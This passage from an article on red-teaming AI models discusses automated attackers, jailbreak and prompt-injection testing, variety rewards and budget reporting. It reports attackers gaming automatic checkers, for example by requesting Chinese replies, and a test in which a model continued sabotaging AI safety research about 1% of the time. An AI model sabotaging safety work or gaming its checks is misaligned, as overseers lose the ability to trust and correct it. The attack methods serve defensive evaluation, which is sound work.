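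The Institute had help that real attackers lack, including access to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. Its result shows that a long automated search can miss attacks that another team finds quickly. It doesn't clearly show that people are better than machines at finding attacks, because OpenAI did not say how much of the Institute's work people did by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, so training on GPT-Red's prompt injections seems to have done little to protect it against jailbreaks.

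In its account of developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has since reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI also calls Astra significantly more robust in long interactions. But no outside group seems to have published an attempt to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 or a later model.

### A better test for blind spots

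Developers should test each model with fresh attackers that had no part in its training, as researchers did with the repaired Go programs. An attacker on the scale of GPT-Red is very expensive, but simpler ones are still useful. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, it typically took 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the model and defense. A developer could run several cheap attackers on every new model and train a large one only for major releases.

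The attackers should also earn rewards for variety. Suppose one kind of attack works 50% of the time and another works 10% of the time. An attacker rewarded only for success will always use the first. Suppose instead that each success earns 1/n, where n is the number of times that kind of attack has succeeded, including the new success. After five successes, the first kind's expected reward is 0.5 / 6, or about 0.08. The second kind, which has not succeeded yet, has an expected reward of 0.1, so the attacker switches to it.

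Researchers at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, trained an automated attacker by rewarding it for trying new kinds of prompts. It covered a wider range than other automated methods and got toxic replies from a chatbot that human experts had safeguarded. Nasr and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Their search kept the best attacks of different lengths and styles, which helped in only a few settings. Rewarding variety means using some attempts on weaker attacks. Variety is also hard to define, because two attacks can use different words to exploit the same mistake.

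Testers can also start the model in rare situations instead of waiting for them to arise, as the Go and chess researchers did with unusual positions. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a separate test in which the AI Security Institute looked for signs that GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research. The Institute confirmed no sabotage when the model worked normally. When it started the model partway through work in which sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time.

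This lets testers find rare failures with far fewer tasks. Suppose such a situation comes up in one of every 10,000 tasks, and the model fails in 1% of those. Testers would need about three million ordinary tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only 300 tasks that start in the situation. But someone has to think of the situation first, and the 1% failure rate doesn't measure how often the model would get into that situation by itself.

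Results should show how success changes with the attacker's budget, because a single figure can hide large differences. With a small budget, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red would have looked about equally good at attacking the coding agent. Testers can measure the budget in attempts, money or working hours, and they should report both the share of attempts that work and the share of scenarios broken. Running 10,000 attempts per scenario costs about 100 times as much as running 100. If success is still rising at the largest budget, an attacker with a larger one would probably do better. If success has leveled off, the attacker tested may just have run out of new attacks to try.

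People still need to check the results. In one exercise, the target was not allowed to use symbols or pictograms, and an attacker learned to ask for replies in Chinese because the automatic checker counted Chinese characters as violations. Nasr and colleagues saw another attacker get high scores by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defense. Human judges also had to correct some of the automatic scoring in their contest.

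People can propose new goals as well. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not cover. Older OpenAI guidance recommends bringing in outsiders with different expertise and languages to refine or expand its staff's testing plans.

Good testers are expensive and hard to find. Nasr and colleagues offered $14,600 to their top seven contestants, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. When these testers judge whether an attack is realistic, they should ask whether someone could carry it out, not whether people normally would. Otherwise they may reject the tedious or embarrassing attacks that the test is supposed to find.
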